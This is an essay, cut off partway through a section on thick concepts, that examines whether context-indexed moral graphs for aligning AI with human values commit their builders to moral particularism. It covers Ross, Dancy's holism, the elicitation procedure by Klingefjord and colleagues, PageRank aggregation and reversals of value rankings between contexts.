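# Moral particularism and context-indexed value comparisons in moral graphs for AI

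## Moral particularism and why a graph of values raises the question

A moral graph is a data structure for guiding an AI system. It connects short written descriptions of values, called values cards, with arrows (or edges). Each arrow records a group's judgement that one value is wiser than another. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, proposed the design for language models and built a first graph with the help of 500 Americans. Each arrow is labelled with a context, such as "When advising someone in distress", and the comparison holds only in that context, so the graph does not rank any value above another outright. This restriction is part of the definition of "wiser". A person considers value A wiser than value B for a context if, once they learn to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B in that context.

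This sounds a lot like moral particularism, a position in moral philosophy often summed up as the view that everything depends on the case. Klingefjord and colleagues call values "highly contextual" and describe moral learning as a series of local improvements that needs no universal rule to justify it. Yet they also want the values in the graph to apply to situations that no human has faced. If what is wise depends on the case, a record of what people found wise in old cases looks like poor guidance for a new one. And if the record does guide well in new cases, one may suspect that it contained general principles all along, qualified by context.

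The slogan "circumstances alter cases" is too weak to settle whether a moral graph is particularist in any interesting sense. Chappell (2005), reviewing *Ethics without Principles* by the leading particularist Jonathan Dancy, objects that the slogan is a platitude which no serious party to the debate denies. Nor does anyone deny that applying a rule takes judgement. The answer depends on what else particularists claim, which takes some vocabulary to explain.

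### Principles, standards and guides

A moral principle is at least a general proposition that uses a moral concept, such as "lying is wrong" or "one ought to keep one's promises". Väyrynen (2011), in *Moral Particularism*, adds two conditions. First, a principle must support claims about what would be the case. If every past act of harming another person had been wrong, "It is wrong to harm others" would correctly summarise those acts, but the summary would not imply that the next such act would be wrong too. Second, a principle must explain, by picking out the features that make acts right or wrong. Any act that exactly fitted a complete description of a right act and the world around it would also be right, since two acts cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. But the description would include facts such as whether the act took place east of Hollywood, and it would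 not explain why the act was right. Particularists can accept both summaries and complete descriptions of this kind. This matters for the moral graph because a store of past judgements appears to be a summary, and showing that it is more than that requires an argument.

Philosophers have used moral principles as standards, which explain why acts are right or wrong, and as guides, which are suited to making decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates the difference with the stock market. "Buy low and sell high" may explain what success consists in, but it is hopeless as advice to an investor, and "have a diversified portfolio" is much better. Utilitarians usually treat their principle that one should maximise happiness as a standard, and rely on common-sense maxims to guide daily conduct. Kant seems to have intended the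 categorical imperative to be both a standard and a guide.

On Väyrynen's account, a guide is good if conscientious people act well more reliably with it than without it. A guide can meet this standard and still be inaccurate. "Killing is wrong" may guide people well even if what makes killing wrong is some narrower feature that not every killing has. A guide also does not have to work mechanically. Väyrynen borrows an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in which someone has to decide whether a war memorial in the form of a Jeep counts as a vehicle under the rule "No vehicles in the park", because the rule does not settle the question.

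### Ross on reasons and verdicts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, which argues the particularist's side, distinguishes two readings of "Don't break your promises." It may mean that every act of promise-breaking is wrong, whatever else there is to be said for it. Or it may mean that promise-breaking always counts against an act, which might still be right on balance. On the second reading, the principle supplies a contributory reason, a consideration that counts for or against an act but doesn't settle the overall verdict alone. That verdict depends on all such considerations together.

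W. D. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, built a moral theory on this distinction. Suppose I have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, and on the way I could prevent a serious accident by breaking the appointment. Everyone agrees that I should break it. The utilitarian explanation is that I would do more good that way. Ross thought it was closer to what people actually think to say that I have two duties, to keep my word and to relieve distress, and that one is more pressing in these circumstances. He called them *prima facie* duties. He apologised for the phrase because it suggests a first impression that may turn out to be false, whereas he meant a duty that remains even when another outweighs it. When I rightly break the promise, I still feel some compunction and owe it to my friend to make up for it. Ross compared this with mechanics, where gravity gives a body a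 tendency to move a certain way, but its actual motion depends on all the forces acting on it.

Ross had principles about what tends to make an act right or wrong, and he was confident of them. His provisional list covered keeping promises, repairing wrongs, returning services, justice, doing good to others, improving oneself and not harming others. He thought that mature reflection shows these principles to be self-evident, much as the axioms of arithmetic are.

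Ross gave no general rules for deciding what to do when duties conflict, except that duties of promise-keeping, reparation and gratitude are especially stringent. If keeping a promise would give one person 1,000 units of good and breaking it would give a stranger 1,001, he was sure that one should keep it. A much larger gap might justify breaking it, but he offered no formula for how large. Quoting Aristotle, he wrote that "the decision rests with perception". He compared judging an act to judging a poem, which may be beautiful in some respects and not in others, and held that no logical procedure leads from these respects to a judgment of the whole.

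Philosophers disagree about how to classify this position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the debate counts Ross as a particularist about overall duty and a generalist about *prima facie* duty. Väyrynen treats the question of whether there are principles for verdicts as a dispute among generalists. The point that matters for the moral graph is that, on Ross's view, verdicts vary freely with the circumstances, but each consideration behind them always counts in the same direction. For example, having made a promise always counts in favour of keeping it.

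### Holism and the funny remark

Dancy denies that reasons have to be so constant. He calls the assumption he finds in Ross atomism. This is the view that if a consideration is a reason for an act in one context, it is a reason for that act in every context where it occurs. Holism is the opposing view that a consideration that is a reason for an act in one context may be no reason in another, or may be a reason against it.

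The stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the debate is the fact that a remark would be funny. That is a reason to make the remark over dinner with friends, but it may be a reason to keep quiet at a graveside, and it is probably no reason either way for someone shouting a warning of fire. An atomist could say that the humour still counts in favour of the remark at the graveside but is outweighed by the family's grief. A holist claims that the humour does not count in favour there at all. Ross already allowed a consideration to outweigh others in one case and be outweighed in another, so holism goes beyond him only if the humour itself stops counting or starts to count against the remark.

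Holism has a strong and a weak version. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a handout for a Harvard seminar, formulates the strong version, on which any non-moral feature that provides a reason in one circumstance could provide an opposite reason, or none, in another. The weak version claims only that nothing in the nature of a reason requires it to be constant. A few reasons might then hold everywhere, but because of their particular content and not because they are reasons. A single reason that never varies would therefore refute only the strong version. The handout argues that one of Dancy's main lines of defence supports only the weak version.

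If a remark's humour counts here and not there, something else about the two situations must explain why. Holists have a vocabulary for these background facts, and the same remark will serve to introduce it. An enabler is a fact that lets a consideration be a reason without being a reason itself. That the company will appreciate the joke is an enabler: it gives nobody a reason to say anything in particular, but without it the humour would not be a reason to speak. A disabler stops a consideration from being a reason. If the remark is funny but also offensive, the offence may cancel the humour altogether, so that the wit is not even a small point in its favour. (Many writers say "defeater" for disabler.)

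Other background facts change only how much a reason counts. An intensifier strengthens it, as when the mood at the table is too sombre and a joke would lift it. An attenuator weakens it, as when half the table has heard the funny remark before. *Hybrid Arguments and Moral Relevance* (Vorobej, 2012) quotes Dancy's example of an attenuator, in which a woman needs help but the trouble is all her own fault. Her need is still a reason to help her, but a weaker one.

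McKeever and Ridge (2007) argue in *Turning on Default Reasons* that enablers and disablers are two ways of describing the same thing, since the absence of an enabler disables, and the absence of every disabler enables. A holist can accept this but must still distinguish a reason from its background. Some atomists reject this distinction by putting everything into the reason. On their view, the reason to make a remark is that it is funny, inoffensive and welcome to this audience, and this reason counts the same way wherever it occurs. Their critics reply that a reason this detailed may seldom occur twice. The two sides disagree about what exactly the reason is in a given case, and examples alone will not settle the matter because each side describes them differently.

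### What Dancy asserts

Particularism is a claim about moral principles, whereas holism is a claim about how reasons work. Dancy once described particularism as the view that there are no substantial, finite and exceptionless moral principles, or at least that we should not expect any. He later wrote, in the 2004 book that Chappell quotes, that whether people can think and judge morally at all "does not depend on the provision of a suitable supply of moral principles". Generalism is the view that moral thought does depend on such a supply.

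As Väyrynen points out, the later version allows for patterns in morality that principles could capture, as long as nothing in morality depends on those patterns. Chappell complains that, taken literally, this version is too easy to defend. People can of course think morally without principles, and the more interesting question is whether they can do it well. Many generalists would accept that this is the point at issue, since they claim that people without principles are unlikely to make reliably correct moral judgements. This is also the question with practical consequences for anyone designing an AI system, because designers want the system to be reliable.

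Particularists can explain how experience helps moral judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on particularism defends the view that an experienced judge knows a range of ways in which a feature such as cruelty can matter, much as a competent speaker knows the many things the word "and" can do in a sentence. If a feature mattered in an earlier case, the judge may infer that it might well matter in the present one, and then check whether it does. Particularists reject the inference that it *must* matter in the present case.

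Dancy and his allies argue for particularism mainly from holism, but their critics dispute that inference. Until someone justifies it, evidence that reasons vary with context supports only holism.

### Commitment and transfer

The moral graph therefore raises two questions that call for different kinds of evidence. The first is whether people who build such a graph, and stand by it, are committed to the view that moral thought does not depend on principles. The answer depends on what follows from the design, so no test of an AI system's performance would settle it. The builders may have had reasons for naming contexts that a generalist could share. For instance, Klingefjord and colleagues complain that a constitution, meaning a short list of principles used in training a model, leaves open which principle should take priority in a given context. A generalist could make that complaint about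 principles as guides while still believing firmly in principles as standards.

The other question is about transfer, or whether recorded values and comparisons can be used correctly in situations that participants did not consider. The evidence has to come largely from testing them in such situations. Success would not by itself refute particularists, since they expect old cases to be instructive. A comparison that is not universally true might still be an adequate guide to the situations an AI system actually meets. Klingefjord and colleagues do not expect transfer to work everywhere, and they allow that some new situations may be so unusual that no value in the graph will apply.

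## How a context-indexed comparison is made and what it records

Klingefjord and colleagues build their moral graph using a procedure they call Moral Graph Elicitation. One arrow in the graph runs from a value called "Inspiring Discipline" to a wiser one called "Igniting Curiosity", and applies in the context "When motivation is an issue". The arrow came from a scenario in which a parent tells a chatbot that their ten-year-old son won't do his homework and spends all his time at the computer, and asks how to make him behave.

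The study had three scenarios, all meant to divide people, and each participant picked one. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a user asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 carried at the US Capitol.

### From a question to a values card

Participants first say what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. Most people reply with goals, rules or slogans, which the procedure does not yet count as values, so a chatbot running on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, interviews them. It may ask what they pay attention to in similar choices, what good thing their rule is meant to protect, when they have lived by the value themselves, or what someone they admire would look for. The aim is to list the things the person attends to when choosing, which the paper calls attentional policies.

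A values card records what a person cares about for its own sake when making a choice. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may want a place that suits an intimate conversation. They care about the intimacy for its own sake, so it can go on the card. They will also check that the restaurant is open, but that doesn't belong on the card because it is only a means to having dinner. This distinction follows the philosopher Charles Taylor, who thought of values as a language for evaluating options, in which one option looks noble and another drab.

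The "Inspiring Discipline" card lists inspiring examples of discipline, role models who embody it, strategies for instilling it, and the sense of achievement it brings. The "Igniting Curiosity" card lists moments when the user's eyes light up, signs of genuine curiosity, and opportunities to guide the user towards their passions. Klingefjord and colleagues treat a card's title as unimportant, since people who use the same word may attend to different things. "Honesty" becomes three separate cards because one person checks the strength of their evidence, another watches for ways the listener could misunderstand, and a third asks whether the words feel true to who they are. If two participants attend to the same things but describe them differently, the system merges their cards. 95% of participants felt that the merged card represented them well.

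A card can still omit something that mattered to the participant. One participant began by saying that abortion was murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. The interview produced a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. The participant accepted it only for conversations with fellow Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own. The participant was clearly asking to limit the value to a context, but the card doesn't record that limit. The chatbot replied that the card would not guide conversations with all users, which is hard to reconcile with the plan to build one shared graph.

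### A context, a story and a vote

A language model, not the participants, writes the contexts in the graph. It reads each scenario and writes one or more short phrases that pick out its morally relevant aspects, such as "When motivation is an issue". *OpenAI x DFT*, an October 2023 report on the same study by the Meaning Alignment Institute, which developed the method, adds that participants see these phrases when they vote on a comparison.

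GPT-4 also looks for pairs of cards in which one might be a wiser version of the other, and writes a story about someone who moves from the less wise card to the wiser one. To prepare a story about moving from discipline to curiosity, for example, it first states that both values were really about a sense of achievement and personal growth. Next it states what the move made clear: curiosity can drive growth and achievement more powerfully than discipline alone. Finally, it reworks the items on the discipline card one at a time, for instance replacing strategies for instilling discipline with guiding people towards their passions.

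The narrator of the finished story used to rely on routines and role models, and often felt exhausted. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy research that took no discipline. The narrator concludes that curiosity can bring growth and achievement in a more enjoyable and sustainable way.

Participants read the story next to the two cards and say whether the narrator became wiser, answering yes, no or not sure. Each participant judges three stories, which the system selects because they are close to that person's own value. If a majority agree that the narrator became wiser, the arrow goes into the graph. The Meaning Alignment Institute's 2023 report describes a stricter rule. The institute dropped an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were too scattered across four options (wiser, less wise, an unrelated concern,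 unsure).

Each arrow is based on few votes. Five hundred people judging three stories each can cast at most 1,500 votes, and the final graph has 100 arrows, so the average is at most 15 votes per arrow. For a typical arrow, the paper's "broad agreement" therefore means agreement within a group of about 15 people.

These voters also read a story written to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues list this as a limitation and call for more work on how far a convincing story can sway people. One test would be to show other participants an equally polished story for the same context, in which someone who flits between enthusiasms discovers discipline. If most of them also said that the narrator had become wiser, we would learn more from the votes about GPT-4's storytelling than about discipline and curiosity.

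### What counts as wiser

A wiser value makes the old one unnecessary in a given context. According to the paper, the new value may do this by clarifying what was really important about the old one, either correcting an error or filling a gap. Taylor calls this gain in understanding an epistemic gain. For example, a parent who moves from discipline to curiosity can say that achievement was always the aim and that curiosity serves it better.

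The other way comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who writes about "more comprehensive" values. Such a value balances the old one against a further concern, for instance by showing when honesty should come before tact. The Meaning Alignment Institute says that more comprehensive does not mean more general, so the cards at both ends of an arrow should be about equally specific.

"Wiser" is therefore narrower than "better". Some participants in the parenting scenario valued a healthy family environment. A parent might come to care about that more than about the child's curiosity, but Klingefjord and colleagues would call this a shift in focus, because the parent now cares about a different good. Participants did not rank either value above the other.

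An arrow ranks ways of choosing rather than replies, so two chatbots that both choose by curiosity could give the parent different advice. It does not mean that discipline is a bad value or that curiosity is the best value for the context, nor does it measure how much wiser curiosity is.

The vote is only indirect evidence that the definition holds, because the definition is about what someone no longer needs after learning to choose by a new value, and most voters have only read about a fictional person who did so. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that the stories make it more likely that voters mean "wiser" in the intended sense but cannot guarantee it.

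### The stored graph

A moral graph is G = (S, C, U, V, E), where S is the set of scenarios, C the contexts, U the participants, V the values cards and E the edges. The paper describes elicitation as a function from (S, U) to (C, V, E). The designers supply the scenarios and participants, and the procedure returns the contexts, cards and edges. The procedure records each comparison as a triple (context, card 1, card 2), in which card 2 is the wiser. The comparison from the parenting scenario is ("When motivation is an issue", "Inspiring Discipline", "Igniting Curiosity").

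Klingefjord and colleagues found their 500 participants through Prolific, a service that recruits people for online research. The sample was representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. Participants took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% arrived at a values card. After merging, the graph had 85 values and 100 edges.

A set of 85 values contains 3,570 possible pairs. The edges cover less than 3% of them, and an even smaller share if each pair is counted separately in every context. Two values may have no edge between them because nobody voted on the pair, because voters saw them as two different goods, or because voters disagreed. The triples do not record the reason.

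Outright disagreement was rare. Klingefjord and colleagues report leaving a conflict out of the graph about 4% of the time. The Meaning Alignment Institute's report gives a different count, with 2 of the 71 possible edges that had enough votes to consider dropped because people disagreed about which value was wiser. Both figures come from pairs that GPT-4 had already picked as plausible improvements, so they do not show how often people would agree about two values chosen at random.

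The graph also contained one small cycle, a loop in which following the arrows leads back to the starting card. The researchers ignored its arrows when they combined the results. They expect cycles when a question is really about who wins and who loses. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, the August 2023 post that set out the original design, explains that if each of two groups votes for whatever protects its own interests, their arrows will point in opposite directions. The post recommends removing those arrows and leaving the dispute to some other procedure.

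### Picking a winner within a context

A context may have several arrows, so a model needs a way to choose which value to use. Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders devised to rank web pages. It models a reader who moves from card to card. At each step, the reader follows an arrow from the current card with a fixed probability, called the damping factor, and otherwise jumps to a random card. If the current card has no outgoing arrows, the reader always jumps. A card's score is the share of time the reader spends there in the long run. The damping factor is usually 0.85, the default in software libraries such as Graphology.

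The paper illustrates the idea with three values in one context. One participant votes that A is wiser than B, and another that D is wiser than A, so the arrows are B → A and A → D. If each letter also stands for its card's score, then:

B = 0.15/3 + 0.85 × D/3

A = 0.15/3 + 0.85 × D/3 + 0.85 × B

D = 0.15/3 + 0.85 × D/3 + 0.85 × A

The first two terms are the same in every line. They come from the random jumps, including those from D, which has no outgoing arrow and so spreads its score evenly. So A is 1.85 times B, and D is B plus 0.85 times A, or about 2.57 times B. Since the scores add up to 1, B is about 0.18, A about 0.34 and D about 0.47.

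PageRank ranks D above A, even though each has one incoming arrow, because D's arrow comes from a card that also has an incoming arrow. The paper compares this to hiring by referral, where you ask everyone for the best person they know and then follow the chain of recommendations.

PageRank does not always rank the value at the end of a chain highest, because an arrow passes on only 85% of a value's score. Suppose ten values each have a single arrow to A, and A's only arrow leads to D. Then A scores 0.33 and D scores 0.32, so A ranks above D even though voters judged D to be wiser. In this set-up, A outranks D once A has seven incoming arrows. That many is unlikely within one context of a graph with only 100 edges, but more likely if someone runs the calculation on many contexts at once.

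The Meaning Alignment Institute offers an argument from trust for counting a vote for A over B in favour of D, when others have voted that D is wiser than A. Suppose Alice thinks that Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. Alice has in effect endorsed Betty's judgement "within this corner of the moral graph", so it may be reasonable to count her as supporting Carla's value too. In the case study, though, people voted on stories about fictional characters. Someone who voted that D is wiser than A may not live by A, as Betty does, and so may not be someone Alice has reason to trust.

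The definition of "wiser" gives some independent support for treating comparisons as transitive, provided the context stays the same. If A preserves everything that mattered about B, and D preserves everything that mattered about A, then D preserves everything that mattered about B. This inference works for one person's judgements but is less secure for majorities, since different people vote on different arrows. Even if everyone voted on every pair, different majorities could favour A over B, B over D and D over A while each voter was consistent, as Condorcet showed.

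Klingefjord and colleagues assume some transitivity and say it seems to hold for at least one step. As evidence, they showed participants their own value next to two neighbours in the graph, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% thought their value's position was fair. An appendix describes the same 89% as endorsing the winning value ahead of their own, which is a stronger claim than the question supports. Under either description, participants were not asked about a value two arrows away from their own.

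Some evidence also suggests that chaining brings out expertise. Klingefjord and colleagues found 60 conversations in which the participant mentioned having had, or considered, an abortion. The most common value among them was "Informed Autonomy", which came up in 22%. As more votes came in, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a ranking by direct votes. The method was designed to have this effect, but the evidence covers only one value in one scenario.

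### Comparisons from different contexts

The argument for chaining fails when the arrows belong to different contexts. Suppose A is wiser than B when motivation is an issue, and D is wiser than A when someone is in distress. A person who learns to choose by D can do without A when comforting people, but may still need A, or even B, when motivating a child. Alice's trust in Betty does not justify the chain either, because Betty judged Carla's value in a different context.

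An invented example will make this easier to follow, since the paper prints no pair of values that change places between contexts. Let "Comfort First" be the value of someone who attends to signs of fear in what a person writes, to ways of making them feel less alone, and to the pace at which they want to talk. Let "Plain Facts" be the value of someone who attends to the facts a choice depends on, to what remains uncertain, and to the cost of waiting. Suppose participants endorse two comparisons:

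- ("When advising someone in distress", "Plain Facts", "Comfort First")
- ("When someone must decide today", "Comfort First", "Plain Facts")

Comfort First is wiser in the first context and Plain Facts is wiser in the second. One can imagine a good story to support each judgment. In the first, the narrator used to answer frightened friends with statistics, but learned that they took nothing in until they were calmer, and then asked for the facts themselves. In the second, the narrator used to soothe friends who faced a deadline, but learned that they suffered most afterwards, because they had chosen without knowing the facts.

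If PageRank runs on each context separately, the wiser value gets 0.65 and the other 0.35, and the winner changes with the context as it should. If it runs on both arrows together, they form a loop and each value gets exactly 0.5. The pooled graph no longer records which value is wiser in which context, the only thing participants were clear about.

A search for cycles could do even more damage. The Meaning Alignment Institute says in its 2023 report that it made no edges that would create loops. If it ignored context when looking for loops, the rule would treat a sensible pair like this one as a conflict. The report also mentions dropping "bidirectional" edges, where people disagreed about the direction, but does not say whether both directions were about the same context.

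The scores reflect what participants were asked only if the calculation keeps each context's arrows separate, and the paper is not clear about whether it does. It says that PageRank gives winning values "for each context", and it prints winners for two contexts in each scenario. But the chart that tracks "Informed Autonomy" gives one rank for the whole abortion scenario, which has more than one context. In the Meaning Alignment Institute's original design, a function first selects the parts of the graph that are morally similar to the user's question, and a second function finds the wisest values within that selection, which could easily include several contexts.

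### Contexts as types, and the missing reasons

"When advising someone in distress" describes a type of situation. It fits conversations about a divorce or a diagnosis, and it may fit many that nobody has had yet. A single arrow therefore covers more than the case that prompted it, even though it covers only one context.

Elsewhere, however, Klingefjord and colleagues write that in their experiments "the context is simply the prompt", meaning the user's question. This matches the original design, in which each edge belonged to a prompt and there were no separate contexts, but it is hard to reconcile with the short phrases they print above their winning values. A prompt is also repeatable, since many parents could type the same question about homework, but it is a much narrower type. An edge that belonged only to the homework question would not apply to a teacher with a bored pupil, but the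 context "when motivation is an issue" covers both cases.

The triples also leave out the reason for the ranking. In the discipline and curiosity story, the reason is that curiosity drives achievement more. Participants read that explanation before they voted, but the stored triple contains only a context and two cards. Someone who saw only the triple might think curiosity is wiser because constant discipline damages the relationship between parent and child. Both explanations support the same arrow, but they lead to different advice about a child who is curious about everything and finishes nothing. If the reason is achievement, this child may be an exception, because curiosity is not producing it. If the reason is the relationship, the parent should still avoid pressing for discipline. Storing the story with the triple would not be enough, since a participant who voted yes may have had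 a reason that the story does not mention.

Comfort First and Plain Facts raise the same difficulty. Perhaps comfort comes first because frightened people cannot take facts in, or perhaps because the facts would hurt them. A nurse who is distressed about her own test results but fully understands them is an exception under the first explanation but not under the second. A model that has only the triple has to infer which explanation applies. One reader made a related point in a comment on *new paper on aligning ai with human values*, a forum post in which the researchers presented their work. The commenter thought that choosing a format for values mainly determines how much of the deliberation people can read and how much they leave to the language model's common sense.

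## Whether a ranking that reverses between contexts shows that reasons are holistic

An edge leaves out the reason for the ranking, so anyone who finds a reversal has to supply the explanation. In the invented example, Comfort First is wiser when advising someone in distress, and Plain Facts is wiser when someone must decide today. It doesn't follow that facts are a reason to speak in one context and not in the other, though an argument from the design of the moral graph to particularism would start with that inference.

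Holism is about considerations that count for or against an act, whereas an edge compares two values, so the example has to be restated in terms of reasons. A values card lists things to attend to, and what a person finds by attending to them can be a reason. Suppose a woman with a worrying test result asks a chatbot what to do. Someone choosing by Comfort First would notice that a reply would make her feel less alone, while someone choosing by Plain Facts would notice that a reply would tell her the odds that a treatment works. Each of these facts seems to count in favour of the reply.

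### Four explanations of a reversal

A holist can explain the reversal by saying that giving the odds counts in a reply's favour when the woman must decide today, but counts against it or not at all when she is in distress, perhaps because panic stops her taking numbers in. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* lists examples of Dancy's with this structure. For example, the fact that I borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to return it to you, but it is no reason at all if you stole the book from the library. Comfort may still count in favour in both contexts, because the ranking can reverse when only one of the two considerations changes.

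Alternatively, both considerations may count in favour in both contexts while their weights change. Distress makes comfort more urgent, and a deadline makes the odds more urgent. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Contours of the Practical Landscape*, point out that someone can think a reason's strength varies with circumstances without being a holist. They treat a change of direction as an extreme case, in which the strength falls below zero. A reversed ranking may show that the strengths changed, but it does not show that either reached zero.

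Comfort and the odds may also keep both their direction and their weight, while another consideration changes which reply is better. If the clinic closes its list tonight, the woman will lose her treatment by waiting, which favours a reply that helps her decide. The Plain Facts card includes what a person would lose by waiting, so it may win under a deadline just because that loss is present. Where nobody has to decide anything, the consideration is absent, which doesn't show that it has changed direction. Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, discusses a variant from the philosopher G. E. Moore, in which the parts of a whole keep their value but the whole is worth more or less than their sum. For example, combining blunt figures with raw fear might make the whole worse than the sum of its parts. Dancy prefers to say that the value of the parts themselves varies.

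Finally, the contexts may involve different values under one name. In the story for the deadline context, the narrator used to soothe friends who had a choice to make. The Comfort First card does not mention soothing. Voters who thought the narrator became wiser may have been rejecting false reassurance, which nobody had put first in the distress context. Errors in merging cards could also put different values under one name, since Klingefjord and colleagues use a language model to judge whether two cards match.

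For each explanation, the table lists invented strengths for a comforting reply and a factual one. In every row, the comforting reply is stronger in the distress case and the factual reply is stronger in the deadline case.

| What changes | Someone in distress | Someone who must decide today |
|---|---|---|
| The direction of the facts | Comfort +3, facts −2 | Comfort +3, facts +5 |
| The weights | Comfort +5, facts +2 | Comfort +2, facts +5 |
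| Other facts in the case | Comfort +3, facts +3, and +2 for comfort because she will stop reading a cold reply | Comfort +3, facts +3, and +2 for facts because waiting is costly |
| The value called "comfort" | Patient listening +5, facts +3 | False reassurance +1, facts +3 |

If *c* is the strength of the whole case for comfort and *f* the strength of the case for facts, an edge records only whether *c* − *f* is positive or negative. A reversal shows that the sign changed, but not whether *f* was ever negative. Even this assumes that strengths can be subtracted. Ross offered no formula for weighing duties, and Dancy denies that judgement consists of adding up pros and cons. If they are right, we can infer even less from an edge about the reasons behind it.

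Both an atomist and a follower of Ross can accept every row except the one in which the facts change direction. A stricter atomist, who thinks weights are also constant, would have to appeal to other facts or to different values. Even a hedonist who believes pleasure and pain are the only reasons is an atomist, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the debate. This hedonist would expect reversals, because comfort makes people happier in some situations and facts do in others.

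If the votes are sound, a reversal shows that no single ranking of these two values is right in every context, which matters to anyone who wants to give a model one fixed list of priorities. But the lower-ranked value may still count strongly in favor of an action, count against it, or not count at all. Even proof that a value changes direction would show only that some considerations vary, not that all of them do. In *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton, 2002), Cullity defends a mixed view on which some considerations change direction between contexts and others never do.

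### What "no longer need" adds

The definition of "wiser" suggests something stronger than outweighing, since people who have learned the wiser value are supposed to "no longer need" the other one in that context. When Ross rightly breaks a promise, he still owes his friend something, so he still needs to consider the promise. If someone who comforts the distressed woman no longer needs Plain Facts at all, the facts may seem to have stopped counting.

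But a value can also become unnecessary because a more comprehensive one covers the same concerns. Someone who has learned when honesty should come before tact may no longer need a separate value of tact. Tact still counts for them, since otherwise they would have nothing to weigh against honesty.

A value that clarifies an older one looks more like evidence of holism. In the homework example, if curiosity leads to achievement better than discipline does, discipline may lose its point. The atomist can answer by distinguishing basic from derivative reasons, a distinction that *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* explains. A feature of an act is a derivative reason if it gives the act some further feature that is the basic reason. In this example, the derivative reason is that the act instils discipline, and the basic reason is that it helps the child achieve something. Derivative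 reasons can change with the circumstances while basic reasons stay the same.

The two invented cards are a harder case, because nothing on the Comfort First card is about facts. If the facts still count when the woman is in distress, a person who chooses by Comfort First alone will miss them and so will still need Plain Facts. On a strict reading of the definition, then, the facts must not count at all in that context. Since they do count under the deadline, this would be holism.

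An atomist can resist this conclusion by looking at the story behind the vote. The narrator's frightened friends asked for the facts on their own once they were calmer. Someone who attends to how fast the woman wants to talk will give her the facts when she asks, so Comfort First covers them indirectly. Or the woman may have no decision to make yet, in which case there are no facts on which her choice depends. Voters also probably did not apply the definition so strictly. Someone who thought comfort merely outweighed the facts could honestly say the narrator had become wiser.

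### Moving the context into the reason

Even if giving the odds does count in favour under the deadline and for nothing when the woman panics, the atomist can include the background facts in the reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Bennett, Crisp, Hooker and Raz have all proposed such "whole" reasons. Here the whole reason might be that the reply gives odds that the woman needs, can take in and has to use today. That reason counts in favour wherever it is present. It is absent when she panics, because she can't take the odds in, so the same reason hasn't counted differently in the two contexts. Hooker suggests that Dancy's distinction between reasons and enablers is unnecessary.

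Cullity reconstructs and rejects one argument for whole reasons. According to this argument, a fact can be a reason only if it is enough by itself to make there be a reason. Giving someone the odds is not enough, since it does her no good if she can't understand them. The reason must therefore include her ability to understand them.

Cullity replies by comparing reasons to explanations, which depend on what people normally expect. If the trees beside a vineyard never flower before the harvest, their failure to flower doesn't explain why birds damaged the grapes this year, even if early blossom would have spared the grapes. Similarly, a person's reason for going to the pub is that they would enjoy it. They would have no such reason if the enjoyment were sadistic, but "it would not be sadistic" isn't part of what moves a sensible person to go.

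Raz argues instead that differences in value are never arbitrary, so something must explain why a fact counts in one case and not another. He objects that particularists leave this explanation out of the reasons. Cullity agrees that there must be an explanation but says it can be a reason for or against something else. For example, the woman's panic is a reason to speak gently to her, though it is no part of the reason to give odds to people who are calm.

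Dancy also rejects whole reasons. He denies that a reason and its enabler can always be combined into a bigger reason. Defenders reply that they never accepted that the two were separate. He also warns that if people add conditions, and then conditions on those conditions, the reason will grow to include nearly every non-moral fact about the act and will be useless for making decisions. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* replies that it is difficult to think of more than three or four such conditions for any of Dancy's own examples. But if a reason did include all its circumstances, atomism would be trivially true. As McNaughton and Rawling point out, such a reason could never occur in different circumstances, so it could never change direction.

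Designers of a moral graph face a similar choice about where to put the context. They could move it into the card, so that "Comfort First" becomes "Comfort First with someone in distress". If they did this for both values in both contexts, the two arrows would connect four different cards. No pair of cards would appear twice, so the reversal would disappear, though nobody would have changed their mind. Any context-indexed graph can be rewritten this way and converted back. Whether a graph contains reversals therefore depends partly on notation, which is a good reason not to infer holism from them.

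One drawback of the rewritten graph is that very detailed reasons may seldom recur, which A. W. Price worries would threaten the ordinary claim that people act for reasons. How often a graph's reasons recur depends on how narrow its contexts are. Distress is common, so a card about comforting people in distress would often be useful. If the context were the exact prompt, a model might never use the same card twice.

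With six contexts, the case study's 85 cards could also grow to as many as 510, each with fewer votes. Someone who cares about comfort when with the sick and someone who cares about it when with schoolchildren would no longer share a card, and the graph would not show that they had anything in common.

On the other hand, some people want the context on the card, like the participant who accepted "Religious Adherence" only for fellow Christians. Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of things that people often attend to together "in a shared choice context", so their cards already have some connection to context. A reasonable compromise would be to put on the card any conditions that the person looks out for, such as whether a frightened reader can take in a number, and to leave the rest on the edge.

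### Honesty, justice and other thick concepts

Many atomists accept that a plain fact about an act, such as that it gives someone the odds, can count for the act in one context and against it in another. They look for constancy in thick concepts, such as honesty, justice and cruelty, which both describe and evaluate. Tsu (2018), in *Reason Holism, Individuation and Embeddedness*, places Hooker, Crisp, and McNaughton and Rawling in this group. All are holists about non-moral considerations and atomists about those expressed in the language of virtue.

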